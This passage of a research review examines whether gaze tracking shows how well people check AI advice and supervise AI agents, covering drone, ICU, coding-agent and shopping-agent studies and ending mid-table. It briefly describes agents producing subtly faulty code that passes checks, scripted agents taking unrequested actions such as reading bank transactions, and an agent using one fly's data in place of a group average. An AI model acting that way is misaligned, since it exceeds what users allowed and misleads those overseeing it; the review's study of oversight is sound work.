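*Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights* (Wu and Feit, 2025) reports a related experiment on this kind of monitoring from the same laboratory. Twenty-eight people watched a screen that showed eight icons for each drone, such as its battery level, wind speed and altitude. They pressed the space bar when a safety value became critical, for example when a battery fell below 10 per cent. The screen highlighted the critical icon in yellow in 33 of the 64 emergencies.

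| Measure | Highlighted | Not highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 96% | 75% |
| Average response time | 1.3 s | 5.2 s |

People looked at the highlights almost immediately, but then searched the rest of the screen less. Every highlight marked a real emergency, so people had no need to verify it. Relying on the highlights was dangerous because the other 31 emergencies were not highlighted, which made them much like silent failures.

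Checking an alarm matters when it can be false. Suppose an alarm reports that a drone's battery is low. The evidence is the battery reading, say 8 per cent.

| Person | Gaze after the alarm | Response | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads the battery level | Confirms after 1.5 s | Appropriate |
| B | Never looks at the battery level | Confirms after 0.6 s | Over-reliance |
| C | Reads the battery level, then rereads every other value | Confirms after 9 s | Under-reliance |

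All three correctly confirm the alarm, and a score based on results and speed would rank B first. But B would also have confirmed a false alarm. "Over-reliance" here has a broader meaning than usual and includes accepting a correct output without checking it. Wu and colleagues argue that judging reliance only by task outcomes can miss whether people checked the AI's messages.

They first recorded people's gaze during AI-assisted monitoring and used it to model how much people relied on the alarms. Gaze patterns related to verification distinguished appropriate reliance from over- and under-reliance, and affected how well people did the task. The researchers then tested the model in a second user study, and report that it reliably detected over- and under-reliance while people were working. Wan and colleagues tested their model of takeover times on a random split of one set of recordings,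 which is a weaker test than a second study.

Wu and colleagues suggest using the model to send messages to people who rely on the AI too much or too little. A message would probably come too late to stop someone like B from confirming the current alarm, but it might make them check the next one. The messages would also need to go mostly to people who aren't checking, or people would learn to ignore them.

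The method suits drone monitoring because the designer knows where the evidence is and roughly how long it takes to read. A glance at a battery level can be enough to verify an alarm. But verifying a medical or legal recommendation might involve several documents, and nobody can say in advance how long an adequate check should take.

### Does a long look at the advice mean reliance or suspicion?

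Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, expected people to look longer at advice when they relied on it more. Participants saw a picture of a structure of 15 coloured cubes and filled in a four-by-four grid to show how it would look from above or, in a harder version, from below. After they had filled in four squares, an AI suggestion appeared. Each person worked with one of three simulated systems. The first was always right, the second made a small error in four trials out of ten, and the third made large errors in all ten.

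In 347 trials from 35 people, those who spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestion tended to give answers closer to it. The correlation was only 0.19 in both versions of the task, so gaze accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in agreement, although the paper calls the correlation strong. Gaze was more closely related to how much people said they had relied on the AI, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.37. It did not correlate significantly with their trust in the AI, which is consistent with the mixed results on gaze and trust in cars.

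Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance. Someone who ignored the perfect system and solved every puzzle correctly would agree with it completely. The same person would match the worst system on 49 per cent of squares, because that system got 49 per cent right on average. People actually matched it on 55 per cent on average, which suggests that they relied little on its suggestions.

Yet people spent about the same share of their time looking at the worst system's suggestions as at the perfect one's. Gaze did not differ significantly between the three systems, although agreement fell from 98 per cent with the perfect one to 55 per cent with the worst. If looking at a suggestion meant relying on it, people should have looked far less at the worst system's.

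Of the 24 participants who mentioned the AI when describing their strategy, 18 said roughly that they finished the puzzle themselves and then compared answers. The gaze data fit this, because the share of time spent looking at the suggestion rose from 12 per cent soon after it appeared to 17 per cent later in the trial. Many of these participants seem to have used the AI to check their own work, so a long look at the suggestion could be a sign of care.

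In an experiment with doctors, more looking went with less acceptance of an AI's advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a paper chart, a vital signs monitor and an AI screen. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI's recommended doses and could change their own. The researchers had written the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe, with extreme under- or overdosing.

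The physicians also had to say whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out, which is close to an override. They would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations includes physicians who asked for senior help. Stopping a safe recommendation wasn't necessarily a mistake, because physicians given the same information chose very different doses.

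Physicians made about 960 fixations on the AI screen after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 700 after a safe one. The strange doses may have made them suspicious. However, in one of each physician's two unsafe cases, a nurse played by a researcher then tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. If the fixation counts included that conversation, part of the difference could reflect extra time in front of the screen.

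The eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for only 19 of the 38 physicians. Senior doctors made up 55 per cent of all participants but only 32 per cent of those 19, so the gaze results apply mainly to junior doctors.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, examined whether those 19 physicians looked more at advice that changed their decisions. They measured the influence of the advice as

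(final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose).

If a physician first chose 100 millilitres an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150, the influence score was 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong correlation between this score and the number of fixations, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. With 19 people, they could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a physician who looks at a recommendation for a long time may be about to adopt or reject it, and the number of fixations does little to show which.

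### Can people check without looking at the evidence?

Measuring gaze on the evidence, as in the drone example, may not work better. The physicians who saw unsafe advice did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more than those who saw safe advice. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the physicians showed no outward sign of trying to "debug" the recommendation.

However, they had examined the patient and chosen a dose before they saw the advice, so they could compare it with what they remembered, which an eye tracker cannot record. Many of them presumably did, since they rejected most of the unsafe recommendations. A system that looked for checking only after the advice appeared would have missed this, so the gaze record needs to start earlier.

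The AI screen also showed four explanations for each recommendation, such as which patient data had influenced it most. In theory, these could help a physician find out why a dose was wrong. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the difference was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to rule out a real effect. They also found no correlation between how useful physicians rated each explanation and how much they had looked at it. Asking people whether they use an explanation is therefore a poor way to find out whether they read it.

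### Less reading when the advice is right

In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 54 people 12 factual claims each, with written evidence, and asked whether each claim was true. Four claims came with correct AI advice, four with wrong advice and four with none. The table shows the average results.

| Measure | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
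| Right decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |

People fixated on the claim and evidence fewer times when they had correct advice than when they had no advice. When the advice was wrong, they looked at the evidence more and took longer to move on to rating their decision than when it was correct. Correct and wrong advice had the same format and similar length, so people must have noticed something in the content. Perhaps they went back to the evidence when the advice contradicted what they had read.

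That would be a sensible way to check, but it makes checking harder to monitor. A program that warned people whenever they spent little time on the evidence would tend to interrupt them when the advice was right, and they may have already read enough to see that the evidence agreed with it.

Participants in the experiment also showed little over-reliance. Wrong advice did not make their decisions worse, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Wrong advice did make people more confident than no advice, possibly because spotting an error reassured them. The study therefore cannot show what gaze looks like when an AI system misleads most of its users.

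### When 79 per cent accuracy is no better than guessing

Sun and colleagues also trained seven types of machine-learning model to predict from gaze whether each decision was right. They tested the models on people left out of the training data. Six of the seven had an accuracy of 0.78 or 0.79, and the paper concludes that eye tracking carries "robust information" about whether a decision is correct.

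But people were right in about 79 per cent of trials. A program that ignored the gaze data and always guessed "right" would also have an accuracy of about 0.79, though it would never identify a wrong decision.

The paper's second measure, the F1 score, has the same weakness here. It combines precision (the share of "right" guesses that are correct) with recall (the share of right decisions that the model labels "right"). For the program that always guesses "right", precision is 0.79 and recall is 1, so

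F1 = 2 × 0.79 × 1 / (0.79 + 1) = 0.88.

The six models also scored 0.88.

A better measure in this case is the AUC, or area under the curve. Most models give each decision a score and label it "right" if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate (the share of right decisions labeled "right") and the false-alarm rate (the share of wrong decisions labeled "right"). The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area beneath it.

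The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen right decision gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for one that cannot tell the two apart, however common right decisions are. For example, 79 right decisions and 21 wrong ones make 1,659 pairs of one right and one wrong decision. A model with an AUC of 0.62 orders about 1,029 of them correctly, compared with about 830 for guessing.

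The table compares some of Sun and colleagues' models, using gaze data from all three conditions, with the program that always guesses "right".

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "right" | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

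The support vector machine did no better than guessing. Logistic regression had by far the lowest accuracy, but it separated right decisions from wrong ones better than the support vector machine did. The best AUC of 0.62 suggests that gaze contains a little information about whether a decision is right, but far too little to pick out someone's mistakes.

Some models reached 0.82 or 0.83 when Sun and colleagues trained and tested them only on trials with wrong advice. This is hardly an improvement, because people were right in 82 per cent of those trials.

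By AUC, gaze predicted the correctness of decisions less well than it predicted mental effort or confidence in all seven types of model, although the paper states the opposite. The best AUC values for effort and confidence were 0.69 and 0.67. Gaze may therefore be a better indicator of how hard or certain a decision felt than of whether it was right. A questionnaire that participants filled in beforehand, about their background, knowledge of AI and tendency to trust technology, predicted correctness at least as well as gaze did with every type of model.

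### Does the meaning of gaze change with the advice?

Sun and colleagues argue that the link between gaze and a person's mental state changes with the advice, so a model trained in one situation may fail in another. This is plausible, since people read differently when the advice is wrong. In one set of models, gaze on the advice helped most to predict whether decisions were correct when the advice was correct, and gaze on the evidence became more important when the advice was wrong. But those models predicted only slightly better than guessing, so it is risky to conclude much from which measures they used.

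The results for confidence are also mixed. The random forest predicted whether someone felt confident most accurately when the advice was correct (0.71, compared with 0.67 in the other two conditions), but its AUC was highest when there was no advice. At least some of the apparent difference between conditions may come from how often people felt confident in each one.

Sun and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each condition and using the one that fits the current trial. This works in an experiment, where the researchers know whether the advice is correct. In real use, that information is usually unavailable, and if the AI system had it, the system could correct the advice without tracking anyone's eyes. The system could more realistically adjust for information it does have, such as whether it has given any advice.

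### Gaze as a sign of disagreement

In *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) asked whether gaze shows that someone disagrees with an AI system. They showed 30 people 154 captioned photographs and said that a machine-learning model had written the captions. Half of the captions contained one wrong word. Participants pressed a button to agree or disagree with each caption, usually within a few seconds, while the researchers recorded their gaze and filmed their faces.

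The models predicted which button people pressed, whether or not that choice was correct. Selim and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of disagreements and the share of agreements that a model identifies. A model that always predicted "agree" would identify every agreement but no disagreements and score 50 per cent, as would a model that always predicted "right" in Sun's experiment.

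The best balanced accuracy was about 57 per cent for people whose data was not used to train the model. Video of their faces did not help, perhaps because few people change expression when they read a wrong word in a caption.

Models trained separately for each person averaged 68.4 per cent, but that is probably too high because Selim and colleagues tried nine combinations of gaze measures and time periods and chose the one that worked best for each participant. Using the same combination for everyone gave averages between 61.6 and 63.1 per cent.

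Choosing the best of nine results favours lucky ones. Each person provided about 136 usable judgements, so an accuracy of around 62 per cent has a standard error of roughly 4 percentage points. If the nine combinations were equally accurate and their results independent, the best result would be about 6 points too high on average. The inflation is probably smaller here because all nine used the same judgements, but it could explain much of the gap between 62 and 68 per cent. Selim and colleagues showed that each person's best combination beat the average of the others, as the best of nine results always does. To avoid the inflation, they would need to choose the combination on some of a person's judgements and test it on the rest.

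Even the lower figures suggest that adjusting to the individual helps, as it does with drivers. But a new user would first have to label many outputs, and the model would need retraining if their habits changed.

A model with a balanced accuracy of 57 per cent would be hard to use. The best model for new people identified about 65 per cent of disagreements, but it also wrongly flagged about half of the captions people agreed with. If someone disagreed with 10 of an AI system's next 100 outputs, the model would catch 6 or 7 of these and raise about 46 false alarms. If each flag prompted a request for feedback, nearly nine out of ten requests would be unnecessary. Selim and colleagues likewise conclude that their results do not yet support fully automated detection of disagreement.

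Better detection of disagreement could still help an AI system detect when a user thinks it has made a mistake, but it would be much less useful for revealing over-reliance. Participants in this experiment judged about 11 per cent of the captions incorrectly, and whenever they accepted a caption containing a wrong word, a perfect detector would have reported that they agreed.

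## Does gaze show whether people are overseeing an AI agent?

People can check an AI system's advice before acting on it, but an AI agent has often finished the work before anyone looks. Its supervisor then has to decide whether to accept changes already made to a file. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people make this decision when an agent writes code, and whether their eye movements show who makes it well, in *Looks Fine to Me*.

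The study began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another tried a few functions of what the agent had built, then moved on without reading the code. A third had become more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. The experiment that followed therefore included some faults with an obvious warning and some without.

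### An agent that writes faulty code

Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each did six short tasks. In each, they asked the agent to write one function, and the agent put its code directly into the file. Participants could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before submitting the code, they had to get it past a set of automatic checks. They were told that these checks covered only basic functionality.

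The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks, a silent defect comparable to a silent failure in a car. Participants did one task of each kind in each of two rounds, and saw their first-round results before starting the second. Smart glasses recorded their gaze, and software logged their typing, tests and messages to the agent.

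One task called for a function that totals each member's charges, ignoring cancelled charges and subtracting refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds as well as cancelled charges. The table below uses invented amounts to show which tests would reveal the error.

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A charge of 40 and a cancelled charge of 25 | 40 | 40 |
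| A charge of 40 and a refund of 40 | 0 | 40 |

The second test is sensible because the requirements mention cancellations, but it cannot expose this defect. The third can, if the person notices that 40 is the wrong answer. They then have to correct the refund rule and test the code again. They could also find the defect by reading the code.

### Where people missed the defects

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result.

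| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Total (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a check beyond the compulsory ones | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Made a check relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Resolved it by this route | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Resolved it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

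In 6 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, the participant made no extra check. In 23, they made only a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 5, they tested for a plausible but different problem. In another 5, they had evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant. In the other 4, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

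The amount of checking is therefore a poor guide to its quality. Participants made extra checks in 37 of the 43 tasks they got wrong, so a company that only counted checks would have thought nearly all its supervisors were doing their job. In the second round, people made extra checks about as often as in the first, but chose them better and understood the results more often. Practice may explain some of this improvement. Some participants also became suspicious when they saw their first results, and one concluded that the questions might contain a trap, but people who use an agent at work seldom get such a clear hint.

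The overall success rate of 39 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people resolved the billing defect, but only one resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 became one long class. Success rose with programming skill, from 17 per cent of silent defects for beginners to 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success.

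### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to evaluate it, such as running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether their oversight had been effective. In 34 of the 43 tasks with a missed defect (79 per cent), the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the second round, average confidence was 3.94 when participants had missed the defect and 4.22 when they had resolved it.

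People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, at least when comparing ratings from the same person. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher in the task where they resolved the defect. However, they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them think they had been more thorough.

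### What the eye movements showed

At first sight, gaze did distinguish success from failure. The table shows averages across all 71 tasks.

| Measure | Defect resolved | Defect missed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations per minute | 146.97 | 167.36 | 0.042 |
| Saccades per minute | 169.04 | 196.66 | 0.034 |
| Average saccade size | 7.14° | 8.42° | 0.009 |

Fewer and smaller eye movements would fit slow, careful reading, but these averages mix differences between tasks with differences between people. Among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other, the number and size of saccades no longer differed significantly between the two tasks. The difference in fixations reversed, and these people made 7.39 more per minute in the task where they succeeded.

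An invented example shows how this can happen. Ana makes 140 fixations a minute and resolves both of her defects, while Ben makes 180 and misses both of his. Chris makes 160 when he misses a defect and 167 when he resolves one. The average is 149 for resolved defects and 173 for missed ones, even though Chris, the only person with one of each, makes more fixations when he succeeds. The averages differ partly because Ana and Ben differ in how often they fixate and in how skilled they are.

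Dissanayake and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that adjusted for task length, task position and repeated measurements of each person. A higher fixation rate was associated with better odds of resolving the defect, with an odds ratio of 1.67, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.87 to 3.22. Because the interval includes 1, the true association could be in either direction. Time on task was a stronger predictor, with an odds ratio of 5.32 and an interval from 2.50 to 11.35. If a person's chance of success was the average 39 per cent, an odds ratio of 1.67 would raise it to 52 per cent, and one of 5.32 would raise it to 78 per cent.

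Time on task is an imperfect warning sign, though. People spent 10.8 minutes on average when they recognised the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, but some of the extra time probably resulted from recognising the defect, because they then had to fix it. Slower tasks also did not have higher success rates. The timetable task took longer on average than the billing task, but almost everyone got the timetable task wrong.

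Participants also spent more of their time not typing when they resolved the defect (62 per cent) than when they missed it (43 per cent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish the two outcomes.

The gaze measures in this experiment all describe how people's eyes moved over a whole task, not whether they looked at the refund rule. Two participants could both make 150 fixations a minute while one compared the refund rule with the requirements and the other reread the agent's summary. Gaze entropy has the same weakness when used to measure drivers' monitoring. The result is good evidence against using general eye movements to detect poor oversight, but the experiment didn't test measures based on what people look at.

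### Measuring which code people look at

For the billing task, a content-based measure might record whether someone looked at the refund requirement, the code that handles refunds, and the result of a test with a refund. Matching gaze to code is difficult. On a desktop screen, a tracking error of one degree covers roughly two lines of code, so a whole function is a safer area of interest than a single line. An agent may also rewrite the file during the session, so a line number may no longer refer to the code the person read.

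*GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that addresses the second problem. It uses a webcam to estimate which lines a developer looks at and saves the on-screen text, so researchers can replay what the developer saw even after the code has changed. A companion program does the same for conversations with an AI assistant. Albarazi and colleagues have not yet evaluated how accurately the tool identifies lines during natural reading. They describe its records as estimates of what people were exposed to, not what they understood.

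Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, measured gaze on particular pieces of code while 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files. Some passages had a label stating that an AI system had written them, and each passage had the label for some participants but not for others. People had written all the code, and the researchers had inserted some faults.

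Participants looked longer at a passage when it had the label. The increase was about 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, for a complex 25-line passage, and negligible for very short ones. Their saccades did not change in length. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of thorough, line-by-line reading, and conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly, although many said they had.

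The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it in their review. Some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. Part of the extra time may therefore come from this comparison rather than from suspicion of AI. The researchers did not score how many faults people found, so the study does not show whether the extra 15 seconds improved the reviews.

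A student debugging code can look near the faulty line and still pick the wrong one. *Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis* (2025) compared students who gave right and wrong answers in debugging exercises and found that their gaze maps were broadly similar. The two groups' gaze did differ statistically in two of the three exercises, so the study is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that gaze on code is uninformative.

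A person can also oversee an agent well without looking at the code. In *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), people using a coding agent looked at the running app in 83 per cent of their cycles of prompting and checking, compared with 47 per cent for people using non-agentic AI. The agent users' most common cycle went straight from the prompt to the app, skipping the code and the AI's written output. Someone who enters a charge and an equal refund in a billing app will find the defect this way, but a measure that covered only gaze on the code would not record the check.

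### How long does a visible failure keep people alert?

Drivers who have just seen their car make a mistake watch it more closely for a while. Dissanayake and colleagues expected a similar effect after the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the 11 tasks came from only six people. If we treat the tasks as independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 29 to 71 per cent for the first group and from 0.2 to 41 per cent for the second. The published counts also disagree slightly. People resolved 13 of the 35 defects in these two groups, or 37 per cent, but elsewhere the paper gives 40 per cent for silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35.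 One more success among the 11 tasks would noticeably weaken the evidence for a fading effect.

Across all the tasks, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure in a round. This comparison is also confounded, because everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round. One success may be enough to make people relax, but a larger experiment would be needed to show this.

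### Supervising a shopping agent

Agents also do everyday tasks that people can supervise without special knowledge. *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 72 people each did three tasks on a mock shopping website. In some tasks, an assistant only recommended what to buy, and the person did the clicking. In others, it filled the cart, chose the delivery option and applied any coupon, and the person could undo its choices. All participants saw brief statements of what the assistant recommended or did, and one group also saw a preview of its actions and a short reason for them.

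With the brief statements, people finished about 26 seconds sooner when the assistant acted for them. They also trusted it less, felt less in control and were more likely to override it (odds ratio 3.03, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 6.88).

These overrides are hard to interpret as oversight. The experiment had no planted errors, so someone who changed the delivery option may just have preferred another one. The definition of an override probably matters too. It meant reversing one of the assistant's choices, for example by taking an item out of the cart. People can ignore a recommendation they dislike, but they have to remove an unwanted item that the assistant has already put in the cart. Overrides could therefore increase even if people agreed with the assistant just as often.

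After the assistant acted, people who saw previews spent a larger share of their time looking at the chat, and looked at the updated cart or controls about a third of a second sooner. They did not look back and forth between the chat and the controls more often, and while the assistant was acting they did so roughly 30 per cent less often than people who saw only brief statements.

The paper interprets this as more efficient checking, since people who know what is about to happen can confirm it quickly, but people could equally have been checking less. If the assistant had ordered shoes in the wrong size, a quick look at the cart would have caught the error only if the person read the size. Previews also changed how much people trusted an assistant that acts. Without previews, trust was about 0.35 points lower on a five-point scale than when the assistant only recommended, and with them it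 was about 0.6 points higher. Because the assistant made no errors in the experiment, the results cannot show whether it deserved the extra trust, or whether that trust would have led people to miss a mistake.

### How developers ration their attention

Outside the laboratory, people choose when to look at an agent's work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, agreed a plan with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it work in real time. Most gave their agents small, short tasks, so this habit might not suit agents that work for hours.

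A year later, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) reported different findings in *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. In the survey, 69 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 40 per cent said they let it run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, so many may do both, depending on the task. The survey shows that people sometimes intervene, but not how much of an agent's work they watch.

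The developers in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues also used four shortcuts when reviewing finished work:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

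*Looks Fine to Me* used silent defects designed to get past people who relied on the second shortcut, and one participant said they had assumed the code was correct because the checks had passed. The fourth shortcut may be the riskiest, because people who use it check least where they are least able to notice a mistake.

People who ration their attention are not necessarily careless. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70 per cent of respondents said they oversee an agent more closely when the task is important or risky. A participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues said much the same, and added that its tasks had felt low-stakes. People might therefore catch more defects in code that matters to them than participants did in the laboratory.

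Gaze is most worth recording after the agent finishes and before the person accepts its work. A developer who watches videos while the agent works, then spends twenty minutes testing the result, may be overseeing it well.

Showing people more of what an agent is doing does not by itself ensure that they notice its actions and errors. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate websites, with the agent's written plan in one panel and its live actions in another. Eight participants said they switched between the panels and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people had a detailed list of an agent's steps to check afterwards but still missed small errors with large effects.

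### Do people read permission requests?

Many agents ask for permission before they delete a file or run a command. Such a request makes it obvious when to look, unlike a silent defect. Of those who answered the questions about permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

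These figures are self-reported, and people are probably less careful than they say. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 93 per cent of its requests. As with drivers' overrides, researchers can't tell from this rate whether people are careless without knowing which requests they should have refused.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used scripted agent requests, so Yan knew which ones went beyond what the user had asked for. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went too far, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person.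 A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions approved when people were asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 40% | 60% |
| An AI model first, then the person | 46% | 54% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 67% | 40% |

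People who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, postponing most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable than the finding that even people who were asked about everything approved many unrequested actions.

Some approvals were reasonable. When participants decided on every action, 88 per cent let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action lowers the approval rate from 40 to 32 per cent. Only 21 per cent let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants also risked nothing by approving, since the bank account and the messages were imaginary.

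Neither Yan nor Salerno and colleagues recorded gaze, but an eye tracker could help explain such approvals. It would add little for the fastest ones. At four words a second, a 20-word request takes five seconds to read, so an approval after half a second already shows that the person has not read it. Gaze would be more useful when someone takes five seconds, because it could show whether they looked at the name of the folder the agent asked to delete or only at the button.

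## Which findings carry over from driving to AI agents?

A finding about drivers should also apply to people who supervise AI agents if it depends on something the two tasks share. Drivers holding a phone take over slowly because they have to put it down first, which has little to do with approving an agent's work. But people may watch a car less once it has driven well for a long time, and they might also watch a reliable agent less. The table compares supervising a Level 2 car with supervising agents that write code, analyse data or buy things.

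| Feature | Level 2 car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | A few seconds | Seconds if the agent acts at once, days if its work waits for approval |
| Where the evidence lies | In one visible scene | In long text, code, logs and test results, or outside the agent's work altogether |
| Whether people know where to look | Usually | Often only after someone has found the error |
| How soon errors show | Usually within seconds | Sometimes months later, or never |
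| Whether people can undo the action | Not after a collision | Usually for a changed file, often not for a payment or an email |
| Supervisor's skill | Can drive the same road unaided | May know less about the work than the agent |
| Systems per person | One | Often several |

A code change can often wait until someone has time to read it, but agents sometimes act too fast for anyone to follow. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London fintech start-up where an agent folded seven code changes into an eighth in 58 seconds. Automatic tests on six of the updated changes did not start until 8 to 11 minutes later. Watching the agent would not have helped, but the company required a separate approval before the combined change could enter the product. When an agent works this fast, requiring approval is probably more useful than having someone watch it.

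The evidence can also be longer than anyone wants to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a field study for the research institute Data & Society, cites a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log contained 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at four words a second. Looking up the birthplaces might be quicker, but it would check only the answer, not how the agents reached it.

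That difference mattered in the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. Its results were within the permitted margin of error, but it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group. Suppose five flies move at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 millimetres a second. The average is 14, so an agent that used only the third fly would get the right answer, but it might be badly wrong with the next five flies. The researchers noticed the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work.

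The laboratory's lead researcher described another error that is even harder to see. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, and MATLAB numbers it 1, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The graph still looks plausible, so a scientist could study it for ten minutes without finding anything wrong.

Design can make it more obvious where to look, though. The same researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as it walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Like a driver watching the road ahead, a scientist checking this plot knows where to look and what a problem looks like.

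Being able to undo an action makes an error less serious, but somebody still has to find the error, which is harder when the agent is better at the work than its supervisor. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents have overtaken human inspection, and cites research that concluded that code reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. A person may still know things the agent does not, such as what real customer data look like. Both engineers in Manji's survey said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code. One of them ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automatic check had passed.

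Finally, a driver supervises one car, while a reviewer may have to check the work of many agents. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), code changes grew to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. AI-written changes were also about 56 per cent longer than others. Supervising many agents well therefore includes deciding which changes a person doesn't need to review, and some companies now let software make that decision. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports on more than 535,000 changes handled by an automated reviewer, which leaves people more time for riskier ones.

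### Which driving measures keep their meaning?

In the next table, "deciding evidence" means the information that shows whether an agent's output is right. For the billing function that ignored refunds, it would include the refund rule.

| Driving measure | Nearest counterpart for agents | Does it keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|
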